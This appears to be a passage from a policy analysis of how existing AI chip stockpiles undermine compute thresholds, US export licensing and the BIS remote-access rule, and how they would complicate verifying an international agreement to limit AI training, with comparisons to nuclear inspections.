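A company can also modify someone else's model with a great deal of training before it takes on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidance, those duties apply only if the company uses more than a third of the original training compute. Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a company could add almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the threshold for a new model. That would take 10,000 H100s about 37 days.

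Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, would regulate large AI companies instead of individual models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball argues that many thresholds failed to cover early reasoning models, even though those models were among the most advanced. His approach would cover everything a known company does with its chips, including uses that a training threshold omits. It would do little about a stockpile whose owner the government has not identified.

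### Are thresholds only for known developers?

Supporters of thresholds can reply that thresholds are meant to make large, well-known developers report what they are doing. Erben and colleagues recommend using them to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Stockpiles matter little for that purpose, because a company cannot easily hide a leading model that it sells to millions of people, and regulators could compare the model's performance with the compute the company declared. Employees can also report violations.

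This is a good defence of the AI Act, because the Act's duties apply to models that developers put on the EU market. It is a weaker defence of thresholds as protection against dangerous models in general, because a government or criminal group might never sell its model. The penalties are also designed for companies that expect to stay in business. California's fine is at most $1 million, while renting enough H100s for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $167 million.

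Another reply is that the most advanced training runs now need more compute than most stockpiles can provide. To help assess this claim, the table lists estimates for past models and an extrapolation for late 2026. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for late 2026. The training times in the table assume 40% utilisation, chips at a single site and no failures.

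| Training run | FLOP | 10,000 A100s | 10,000 H100s | Horinger data centre (81,000 H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 30 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 months | 2 months | 8 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 months | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 20 months | 6 months | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Late 2026, extrapolated | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 12 years | 4 years | 6 months |

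The reply holds for a single company with 10,000 old chips, which would fall too far behind to catch up, but not for a country. The 160,000 H100e of A800s and H800s that China bought before the 2023 ban could do the late-2026 run in about three months if one developer controlled them all.

A stockpiler that replicated one large training run would still have far less total compute than a leading developer. A reserve of 100,000 H100 equivalents would have matched all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, but only a quarter of it a year later and 6% at the end of 2025.

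The holder of a small chip reserve benefits from delaying a training run. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, matching the late-2026 model would take about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. The chips still working from a reserve of 10,000 H100s could do that in a little over six months, so the holder would finish in about two and a half years, sooner than by starting now.

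These trends are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues favour raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would limit the paperwork to fewer developers. But the increase would also let the owner of 10,000 H100s train for about 290 days before any duty applied, instead of 29. On the estimate above, even GPT-5 would fall below the higher threshold.

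*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. This would keep old chips covered as training methods improve, but it would also cover more small developers each year. If the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, the owner of 10,000 H100s would have to report after three days of training.

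## Effects on licensing, and rules that reach chips already sold

Compute thresholds fail when a regulator does not know who has the chips. Licensing gives the regulator this information at the start, because a seller has to name the buyer when applying for a licence. BIS can block an export, but once the chips arrive it can only punish a buyer who breaks the licence terms, and a buyer with a large reserve of chips has less to fear from punishment.

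### What a licence can demand

The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China shows how much a government can ask of an exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the exporter to describe the buyer's security measures, give the chip's specifications, and report how many units it has shipped in the United States, which BIS needs to apply the 50% cap. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and list the chips' remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* points out that conditions on the hardware therefore also restrict renting it out.

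| Condition | Check before shipment | Check after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: at most half of US shipments | BIS compares sales figures | None needed |
| Performance: TPP below 21,000, with a limit on memory speed | An American laboratory tests a sample | None needed |
| End user: the buyer screens its own customers | BIS reads the buyer's procedures | BIS needs the buyer's records or an inspection |
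| Use: no military use, no banned remote users | BIS reads the exporter's list | The same, for as long as the chips run |

BIS fixes the quantity and performance of the chips before they leave the United States, but the conditions on users and uses are promises about several years of behaviour in another country. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit those promises inside China, where owners can move chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. China also encourages its civilian and military industries to share technology, so even an honest declaration of civilian use may not rule out military benefit.

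### How a reserve changes the bargain

After delivery, the main thing BIS can take from a Chinese buyer is the next licence. Suppose a company considers reselling some of its licensed chips to a banned buyer. Each one earns it the gap between the licensed price and the higher Chinese market price. If BIS finds out and refuses further licences, the company has to pay the same gap on every chip it would otherwise have bought under licence. The gap cancels out, so reselling is a bad bet if:

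**chance that BIS finds out × future licensed chips lost > chips resold**

A company that expects to buy 10,000 more licensed chips and resells 1,000 loses on average if the chance of being caught and cut off is above 10%. If it has enough chips in reserve to do without 8,000 of the 10,000, the chance has to be above 50%. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of smuggling is detected, which would deter the company without a reserve but not the company with one. This calculation leaves out fines, prosecution and blacklisting, which matter a great deal to a company with business abroad.

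A reserve also weakens the threat to stop sales altogether. Buyer B, from the leverage example, can follow its plan for two years after Washington bans sales, while the seller loses 200,000 chip sales, or about $5 billion at $25,000 each. The ban therefore hurts the country making the threat before it hurts B, and B can hold out if it believes lobbying or an election will end the ban within two years.

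Stockpiling partly softened the effect of the H20 ban of April 2025 on Chinese companies. They had rushed to buy seven to eight weeks' extra supply beforehand, and the ban lasted about three months. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in one quarter. Chinese companies also lost chips they wanted, but their reserve covered perhaps half of the shortfall.

The seller loses much less when it has more orders than chips, because it can sell the chips to someone else. Nvidia could not do this with the H20, which it had designed for China, and can only partly do it with the H200, because American data centres have begun to retire theirs.

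A threat to cut off supply is strongest for whatever the buyer will run out of first, as China's requests for high-bandwidth memory in trade talks suggest. But each threat also gives buyers a reason to stockpile more, which makes the same threat weaker the next time.

### Do continued sales keep buyers dependent?

One argument for the H200 policy is that continued sales would make a later threat to stop them more effective. If Chinese companies keep buying American chips, their engineers keep writing software for them, and Huawei earns less money to improve its own. On this view, a ban gives up that threat, and keeping it is worth letting Chinese companies build a reserve of chips.

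This depends on Chinese companies buying the chips and buying fewer from Huawei as a result. Beijing can prevent both. Tang and Tran cite reports that it made some import approvals conditional on buying domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio. If the 70% had to be domestic and the ratio counted compute, companies could import at most about 370,000 H200s, given Huawei's expected 2026 output of about 870,000 H100e. Tang and Tran concluded in February 2026 that H200 imports would probably supplement domestic chips temporarily while Chinese production grew, and that the policy did not seem to be changing China's drive to replace American chips.

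Events since then mostly support them. Beijing let in very few H200s, left about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong, and told companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference. Huawei had more orders than it could fill, so an H200 sold to Alibaba in 2026 would have added to Alibaba's stock while hardly reducing Huawei's sales.

Still, the H200 reversal is an imperfect test of the argument that sales preserve Chinese dependence, because the large sales it assumes never happened. It does show that Washington cannot create dependence by offering to sell chips when Beijing limits what companies may buy. Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips after four years of bans, and in November sellers were asking five to six times the US price for a B300 server. That dependence survived without legal sales, which is evidence against the view that sales are needed to preserve it.

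Licence conditions are another problem for the argument. Tang and Tran note that stricter customer checks make a country more afraid of spying and give it a reason to rely on its own chips. So the conditions that make an H200 sale safer also make the buying country less likely to depend on imported chips in the long run.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and for years American export rules did not stop this. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing cloud computing is not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

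BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026). Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The rule regulates the chips themselves, because BIS has authority over exports but not over cloud services as such.

A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS counts a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company operates. The same rules apply to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS decides applications case by case.

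Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. At the US price of a B300 server, 300 similar chips would cost about $21 million. The limit is fairly low. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

BIS adds up the compute in linked data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by giving one Chinese customer 700 H100s in each of ten connected buildings. But a customer might rent 700 from each of ten unrelated companies and train across all 7,000 with a method such as DiLoCo. It is unclear whether the customer's own connections would make those sites linked, and each company might not know that the customer was renting from the others.

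Some members of Tang and Tran's working group suggested that if users can split a job among ten clusters, limits may have to be ten times lower. Here that would mean 1,200,000 TPP, or about 76 H100s (fewer than ten servers). A limit that low would cover many ordinary start-ups and university groups. Finding customers who split their rentals would also mean comparing payments and usage across accounts, which would somewhat reduce everyone else's privacy.

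The data-centre licence requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time, and in US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. The older licence requirement for selling chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad is stricter. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), an exporter can violate it without knowing who the buyer's parent company is.

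If a data centre buys chips for local customers and starts renting them to Chinese companies a year later, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a holder who had no part in the original sale, including a second-hand buyer. The requirement also covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

Data centres that gave Chinese companies this much compute before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

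Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the sellers file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). These companies still need a licence to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. A country that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions or harsher measures.

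The main exemption is for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that shops and social media companies show their users. BIS argues that these systems do not pose the same threat. But the same chips can train a language model at other times, so how well the exemption works depends on how well the operator knows what its customer is running.

### Which installed chips the rule reaches

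| Chips | Does the rule reach them? |
|---|---|
| New chips for an overseas data centre with large Chinese customers | Yes, before delivery |
| Chips already abroad, if the owner starts renting them to such customers | Yes, the owner needs a licence |
| Chips already abroad that such customers were renting before 19 November | Partly, through the threat to future supplies |
| Chips already in the five countries, if the owner resells them there | Yes, unless the buyer is American |
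| Chips abroad below the limit, or running recommender systems | No |
| Chips in American data centres | Probably not, because nobody exports them |
| Chips already in China | Existing licence rules apply, but the new limit on rentals adds almost nothing |

In practice, the new rule therefore can't reach China's own stock of American chips or Huawei's chips. But Chinese companies may rent a large amount of compute abroad. If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites were similar to Megaspeed's missing ones, they would come to about 190,000 H100e, roughly 11% of the compute China added to its own stock through 2025. It is unclear how many of them Chinese companies used.

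Suppose a Chinese company owns 60,000 H100e at home and rents 40,000 in Malaysia. Before November, a ban on chip sales gave Washington no leverage over the compute the company was already using. The new rule gives it leverage over the rented 40%, provided that the Malaysian operator cooperates.

Most operators will probably obey the new rule, because they need Nvidia's next chips to stay competitive and can look for other customers for the ones they have. An operator that has finished building, has long contracts with Chinese customers and does not plan to buy again has much less reason to obey. BIS can put such a company on the Entity List, but that also works mainly by blocking future purchases. The new rule therefore has the same weakness as an ordinary licence when applied to existing services.

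The rule could also push Chinese companies from renting to owning. Tang and Tran warned in February that tighter limits on cloud access might increase pressure on the grey market. Shenzhen sellers asked high prices after the rule, during the sell-off in Southeast Asia, which fits that warning. Owned chips inside China are harder for BIS to reach than rented ones in Malaysia. If smugglers move a large part of the rented compute to China, the rule will have reduced Washington's control over it.

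### Were the earlier rentals legal?

In the rule, BIS also makes claims about data centres that served Chinese companies before November. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". The firm's clients include the kinds of companies the claims would hurt, but the disagreement is real.

Wiley's alert says that, given the opinions of 2009 and 2014, US export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access before the rule. But BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence for chips that are "for" companies headquartered in China, even outside China.

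The dispute probably depends on how that word is interpreted. If a Malaysian firm buys 5,000 chips and rents all of them to one Chinese company, a prosecutor could argue that the chips were for the Chinese company from the start, so the seller needed a licence. The Malaysian firm could reply that it owned the chips and sold only computing time, which BIS had twice said was not an export.

Congress has treated the law as unclear. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says would expand BIS's authority to cover remote access. The House committee on China presented the bill as clarifying existing law. The bill then still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

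The data centres seem to have the better case on ordinary renting because they relied on BIS's published view. BIS's case is stronger where a seller knew that a data centre existed to serve one Chinese customer.

The answer matters for chips already installed. General Prohibition Ten, a provision of US export law, forbids people to use, store, sell or service goods they know were exported illegally. If the earlier sales were illegal, a company repairing those servers could break the law too. The May 2026 guidance relieves some of this worry by allowing "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they hold. Hogan Lovells reads this as suggesting that they would not breach the prohibition.

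But the permission lasts only "until further notice", and Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance does not define a bona fide operator. BIS could withdraw the permission without any new chip being sold or blocked. That gives BIS more power over chips already sold than most of its other tools do, although withdrawing the permission would alarm lawful owners and their lenders. The 90-day clause threatens future restrictions, not penalties for past conduct, which suggests that BIS is not eager to go that far.

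### Resales within a country

American export law also covers sales inside a foreign country. The January 2026 policy keeps a presumption of denial for resales of H200-class chips within China, so a company that gets them under licence cannot lawfully sell them to another company there without permission from BIS, which would normally refuse. The same restriction applies to every later owner.

In principle, this control works on chips already sold, but BIS rarely learns of a sale on the Chinese grey market. The control is more useful in Singapore or Malaysia, where the local authorities sometimes cooperate and many owners want to keep buying from American suppliers.

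### Nvidia's own conditions

Nvidia can set terms without waiting for a government. In early November 2026 it reportedly told data-centre customers outside China that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside the country (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*).

A limit on revenue is a crude substitute for a limit on compute. Under Nvidia's terms, a cloud company with $100 million of revenue could still earn $49 million from Chinese customers. Renting a B200 continuously for a year cost about $59,000 at September's prices, so $49 million would rent about 830 of them, or 33 million TPP, nearly three times BIS's limit. A small company that rents all of its 100 chips to a Chinese start-up would exceed Nvidia's limit but not BIS's. Nvidia's customers might also meet its terms by moving their Chinese business into a separate company.

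The demand can affect installed chips because a customer has to change how it uses them in order to buy more. It has no effect on a company that has stopped buying. Nvidia also might not enforce it reliably, since it earns money from every extra chip its customers order.

### Refusing repairs, parts and software

A supplier that can't take back its chips can still stop supporting them, but this shrinks a stockpile slowly. Losses of 9% a year, the cautious estimate for a stockpile, leave about five-sixths of it working after two years. If refusing repairs made every hardware failure permanent, a little under 60% would be left, at the lower of the failure rates that IBM reported (24% a year). A complete refusal could therefore remove at most about another quarter of the original stock in two years. The real effect would be smaller, because a restart fixes many faults and an owner can use parts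 from broken servers to repair others. The same tactic is more powerful against chipmaking machines, which need constant maintenance.

Refusing software updates does less damage at first, because an owner can keep using the version it has and copies are easy to pass on. The owner loses future improvements, which can be as large as the gains Alpine Macro's note reported for the A100. Chinese engineers could write some of those improvements themselves, and much AI software is free to download.

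Software that needs a key is easier to cut off after a sale than an AI chip, which normally runs without one. In its December 2024 rule, BIS clarified its controls on the keys that let customers use products such as software tools. If a key expires, the supplier can cut off a product it sold years ago by refusing to renew the key. That could matter to Chinese chip designers, who depend on specialised design software.

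### Chips that need a renewable licence

Some researchers have proposed building a similar key into the chips. The maker would put a small protected circuit in each one that recognises a digital signature only the licensing authority could produce. The authority would issue signed files, each letting one chip run for a set number of hours. The chip would count its hours of use and, once they ran out, slow down or stop until the owner loaded a new file. This would not need an internet connection.

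Nvidia's current technology does not do this. Tang and Tran describe Nvidia software that estimates which country a chip is in, and Nvidia has stressed that the software cannot switch a chip off.

A renewable licence would change the bargain with a stockpiler more than any other measure here. Buyer B's 200,000 chips protect it because they run whether or not Washington approves. If each came with six months of running time, B could use all of them for six months, or half at a time for a year, before it needed Washington to renew the licences. Shorter licences would give the authority more control, but lawful owners would face more paperwork and a greater risk that a mistake or a cyberattack would shut down their chips.

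The main limitation is that such a system covers only chips built with it. If every new chip had the circuit and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all compute would have it after one year and 84% after two. The share of China's compute with the circuit would be much lower, because its stock consists largely of older Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and Huawei chips. Chip designs also take years to prepare, so news of the change would probably leak, giving buyers a good reason to stock up on the last chips without the circuit.

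The circuit would also have to resist tampering by an owner with physical possession of the chip and plenty of time. A government that wanted to unlock 100,000 stored chips could have a laboratory study one of them. If the laboratory found a flaw in the design, the government might be able to use it to unlock the rest.

In principle the maker could add a weaker version to some existing chips by updating the software built into them. But the owner has to install the update, and a stockpiler would have no reason to.

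## Effects on verifying international agreements

An international agreement to limit AI training would have to cover the chips already in use as well as new ones. The parties would need to establish at the outset how many chips each country has, and every past sale, resale and breakdown makes that number less certain.

### Correct and complete declarations

An agreement would normally start with each government declaring its chips. A declaration is correct if the listed chips are where the government says they are, and complete if the government has left no chips out.

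Correctness is fairly cheap to check. Suppose a government declares a million chips and 1% of them are missing. Inspectors who look for 300 of them, chosen at random by serial number, have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The same sample would do for a country with ten million chips. But no sample from the list can reveal a chip that isn't on it. To check completeness, inspectors need their own estimate of the total:

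**chips a country should have = chips made there + imports − exports − chips destroyed**

Smuggling makes this sum too low for the country that received the chips and too high for the country they left. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the company that owned them. (The total matches Epoch AI's estimate in H100e, so the unit is probably H100e.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group. That is close to the 1.09 million H100e that China added through legal purchases and its own production, so the figure seems to leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's data probably still lists many of those under their first buyers in other countries.

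Chip failures add further error to counts of working chips. At a failure rate of 4% a year, about 800,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would fail within a year. A government could hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

Even an honest government could submit an incomplete list. A Chinese company that bought smuggled servers has good reason to hide them from its own authorities, since an entry on an international register would show the US government that someone had broken American law.

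### How three proposals treat existing chips

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that DeepSeek's V3 exceeded. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

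Under the draft, any set of chips totalling more than 16 H100e would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find, list and gather these clusters, and would update the list at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so there would be no advantage in reporting working chips as broken.

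An appendix gives a schedule that starts with the largest clusters. The last column shows how long a cluster of each size would take to break the ban, assuming, as the plan does, 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

| Clusters larger than | Under monitoring by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days |
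| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely follow the time a cluster would need to reach the limit, which is a sensible way to set priorities. But the two-year deadline for the smallest clusters conflicts with the 120 days in the treaty text. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult, so the longer deadline is probably more realistic.

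Scher and colleagues also consider the objection that governments could ignore old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them. They reply that the absolute number matters, since the old chips could still train a dangerous model. Their reply is right for a fixed limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP. They also reject voluntary registration, because each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes in more detail how inspections would work. Governments would report their data centres and the number of chips in each, and inspectors would visit to check a random sample. Cameras and controls at the exits would stop anyone from moving chips out between visits. Inspections could start without new technology, but governments would have to give foreign inspectors regular access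 to their data centres.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and several such sites could share one training run. A navy could power them with its reactors. The US Navy has at least 100, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

Chips could report their own location instead of being checked in visits, but Scher and Thiergart think this is at least two years away from being secure enough. They suggest adding a small secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips, which they estimate would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. This would help only with chips that inspectors have already found, because installing the parts requires physical access.

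Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published by Oxford University in July 2025, are more optimistic, although they start from four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better methods may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
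- Treaties may have to cover that secret work too.

Under these assumptions, Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. One scheme would install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides trust, where they could check each other's computations without revealing secrets. A plan that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

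The initial count of chips becomes much harder if small sites can train a large model together, because inspectors then have to find those sites too. Inspectors can use monitoring hardware to see what a known data centre is doing, but they can't install it at a site they don't know about.

The three proposals agree on much, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because Aaron Scher of MIRI helped write all three.

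### What a 5% error would hide

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). If governments failed to declare 5% of that, more than 750,000 H100e would remain outside the agreement. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days.

The stock has grown a lot since then. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI figures for July 2026, when the largest sites had about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100e. This total may be too high for July, because the 12 million seems to include unfinished sites, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would have given only about 31 million by then. At the same growth rate, the total would reach 44 million in November,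 so that estimate is reasonable for late 2026.

| World stock | Undeclared at 5% | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million H100e | 750,000 | 3.9 days | 1 gigawatt |
| 20 million H100e | 1 million | 2.9 days | 1.3 gigawatts |
| 44 million H100e | 2.2 million | 1.3 days | 2.9 gigawatts |

The power column is based on an estimate that 15 million H100e need over 10 gigawatts, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That figure covers only the chips, so the table doubles it to include the rest of the data centre. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the last row is probably somewhat too high.

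The times are a measure of total capacity, since nobody could easily run 2.2 million hidden chips as one machine.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million of the 20.2 million, or 5%, would still have no known owner after a more thorough search. Their estimate relies on public information. The error could be smaller than 5% because Nvidia and the server builders could identify many more buyers from their sales records.

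If the United States and China each hid the same percentage of their chips, the American stockpile would be much larger. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the world's compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If these shares hold for the whole stock, 5% of the world total would be half of China's compute, which it could hardly hide. If each country hid 5% of its own chips, the United States would have about 1.6 million H100e hidden and China about 220,000. The Chinese government would therefore have more reason to worry about an incomplete American declaration than the American government would about an incomplete Chinese one.

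### How visible hidden chips would be

Almost 3 gigawatts is the output of about three large nuclear reactors. If the chips were running in a few big data centres, satellites would show the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But finding a site does not establish how many chips it contains. For example, Cottier and Bye's high estimate for Huawei's Horinger site is about four times their low one.

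A government hiding chips would probably spread them out. The 2.2 million H100e could go into 220 sites of 10,000, each drawing about 10 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. Each site would need cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. One researcher's software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, but it is plausible that smaller data centres are harder to detect.

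A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

Staff could also expose a large secret programme. Suppose each of the 220 sites needs 20 people to run and guard it, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the programme in a given year. The chance that none of the 4,400 staff reported it in the first year would be about 1%, compared with 98% for a programme with a single site. These inputs are illustrative, and a government could choose loyal staff, but the risk of exposure rises with the size of the programme.

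The power and staff estimates apply only to chips that are running. The 750,000 H100e in the first example would be about 94,000 servers if they were all H100s. At about 0.15 cubic metres each, those would fit in a medium-sized warehouse with a few guards. The chips couldn't train anything there, and a government that wanted to use them later would need a gigawatt of power ready. It could build ordinary data centres in advance, or replace the older computers in existing ones.

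### Small stocks and low limits

A violator needs far less than 5% of the world's chips. The next table shows how many H100s it would take to break each limit in one year at 40% utilisation.

| Limit | H100s needed | Share of 44 million | Approximate power | What the site would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 0.2% | 100 megawatts | A large data centre |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 0.02% | 10 megawatts | A small building with unusual cooling |
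| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 0.002% | 1 megawatt | A building with a hotel's chillers |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 0.0002% | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container |

Outside estimates are far too coarse to verify a total number of chips to within 0.02%. Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by about a factor of two for most of its sales figures. Adding many estimates cancels some of the error, but not enough to reach that accuracy. Inspectors would need the chipmakers' records of individual chips.

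Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements, four of which set a firm ban on training above some limit. Two of the four set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10²⁵, and MIRI's draft has the lowest, at 10²⁴. Satellites could probably find a single site able to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, but they would have little chance of finding one that could exceed only 10²⁴. A lower limit rules out more of the dangerous models but requires a much more complete count of chips.

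Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They add that if governments track all new chips reliably, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. If that search missed some chips, tracking new ones would not reveal them, so the error would last as long as the missed chips worked.

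### What nuclear inspectors learned about old stocks

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an initial report on its nuclear material. Inspectors mostly checked whether these reports were correct until 1991, when they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites.

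North Korea's 1992 declaration was also incomplete. It reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

South Africa's case shows how inspectors can verify a stockpile built before full inspections began. The country had produced highly enriched uranium for more than a decade when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. IAEA staff used the operating records of its enrichment plant to estimate how much the plant could have made, and compared this with the declared stock. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The inspectors then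 also examined the weapons programme, and found that the declared uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

South Africa wanted the inspectors to believe it and opened its sites and records to them. It also had one government programme to account for, whereas chips belong to thousands of private owners, who have traded them across borders, sometimes illegally.

Chips are easier to verify in some other ways. Each chip has a serial number, unlike uranium. Belfield notes that equipment covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, depending on the item, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. An estimate of total chip production should therefore be fairly accurate, though it would not show where the chips are now.

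Uranium enrichment and plutonium production leave physical traces that inspectors can find years later, but a chip used for a secret training run looks the same as one used for a chatbot.

The largest difference is political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the five recognised nuclear powers to declare all their material, but an AI agreement would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most to declare. Scher and colleagues point to arms treaties between Washington and Moscow as a closer precedent. Under START I, signed in 1991, the two sides exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years.

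Governments have also disagreed about whether to count existing stocks. In the 1990s they agreed to seek a treaty to end the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, but left open whether it would cover existing material. Pakistan, which worries about India's larger stock, argues that a ban on new production alone would make its disadvantage permanent. The United States and most other nuclear powers want the treaty to cover only future production. Pakistan blocked the start of formal negotiations in 2009, and the dispute held them up for years.

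China would be in a position like Pakistan's if an AI agreement covered only new chips, because the United States has about seven times as much compute. This gap matters less if chip production continues, but an agreement that also limited production would keep existing chips important for much longer. Stricter limits on new chips therefore increase the need to settle what happens to the old ones.

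### Hoarding before a treaty

Governments would probably negotiate for a year or more, which would give anyone following the talks time to buy chips. The break-even condition for stockpiling before an export control also applies to stockpiling before an agreement.

The terms under discussion would affect how buyers stockpile chips. If an agreement let each country keep or replace the chips it had declared, governments would want to declare as many as possible and would buy openly. If it placed heavy restrictions on declared chips, they would have more reason to buy through front companies and declare less. MIRI's draft has some of both kinds of terms, since it puts declared clusters under constant inspection but allows chip production to continue so that ageing chips can be replaced.

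Ordinary growth would add even more to the problem. If sales have followed their recent trend, the world is adding more than 3 million H100e a month in late 2026, and its total stock would grow about 2.5-fold during a year of talks. Chipmakers already sell nearly everything they can produce, so hoarding would mostly change who gets the chips and how well sales are recorded.

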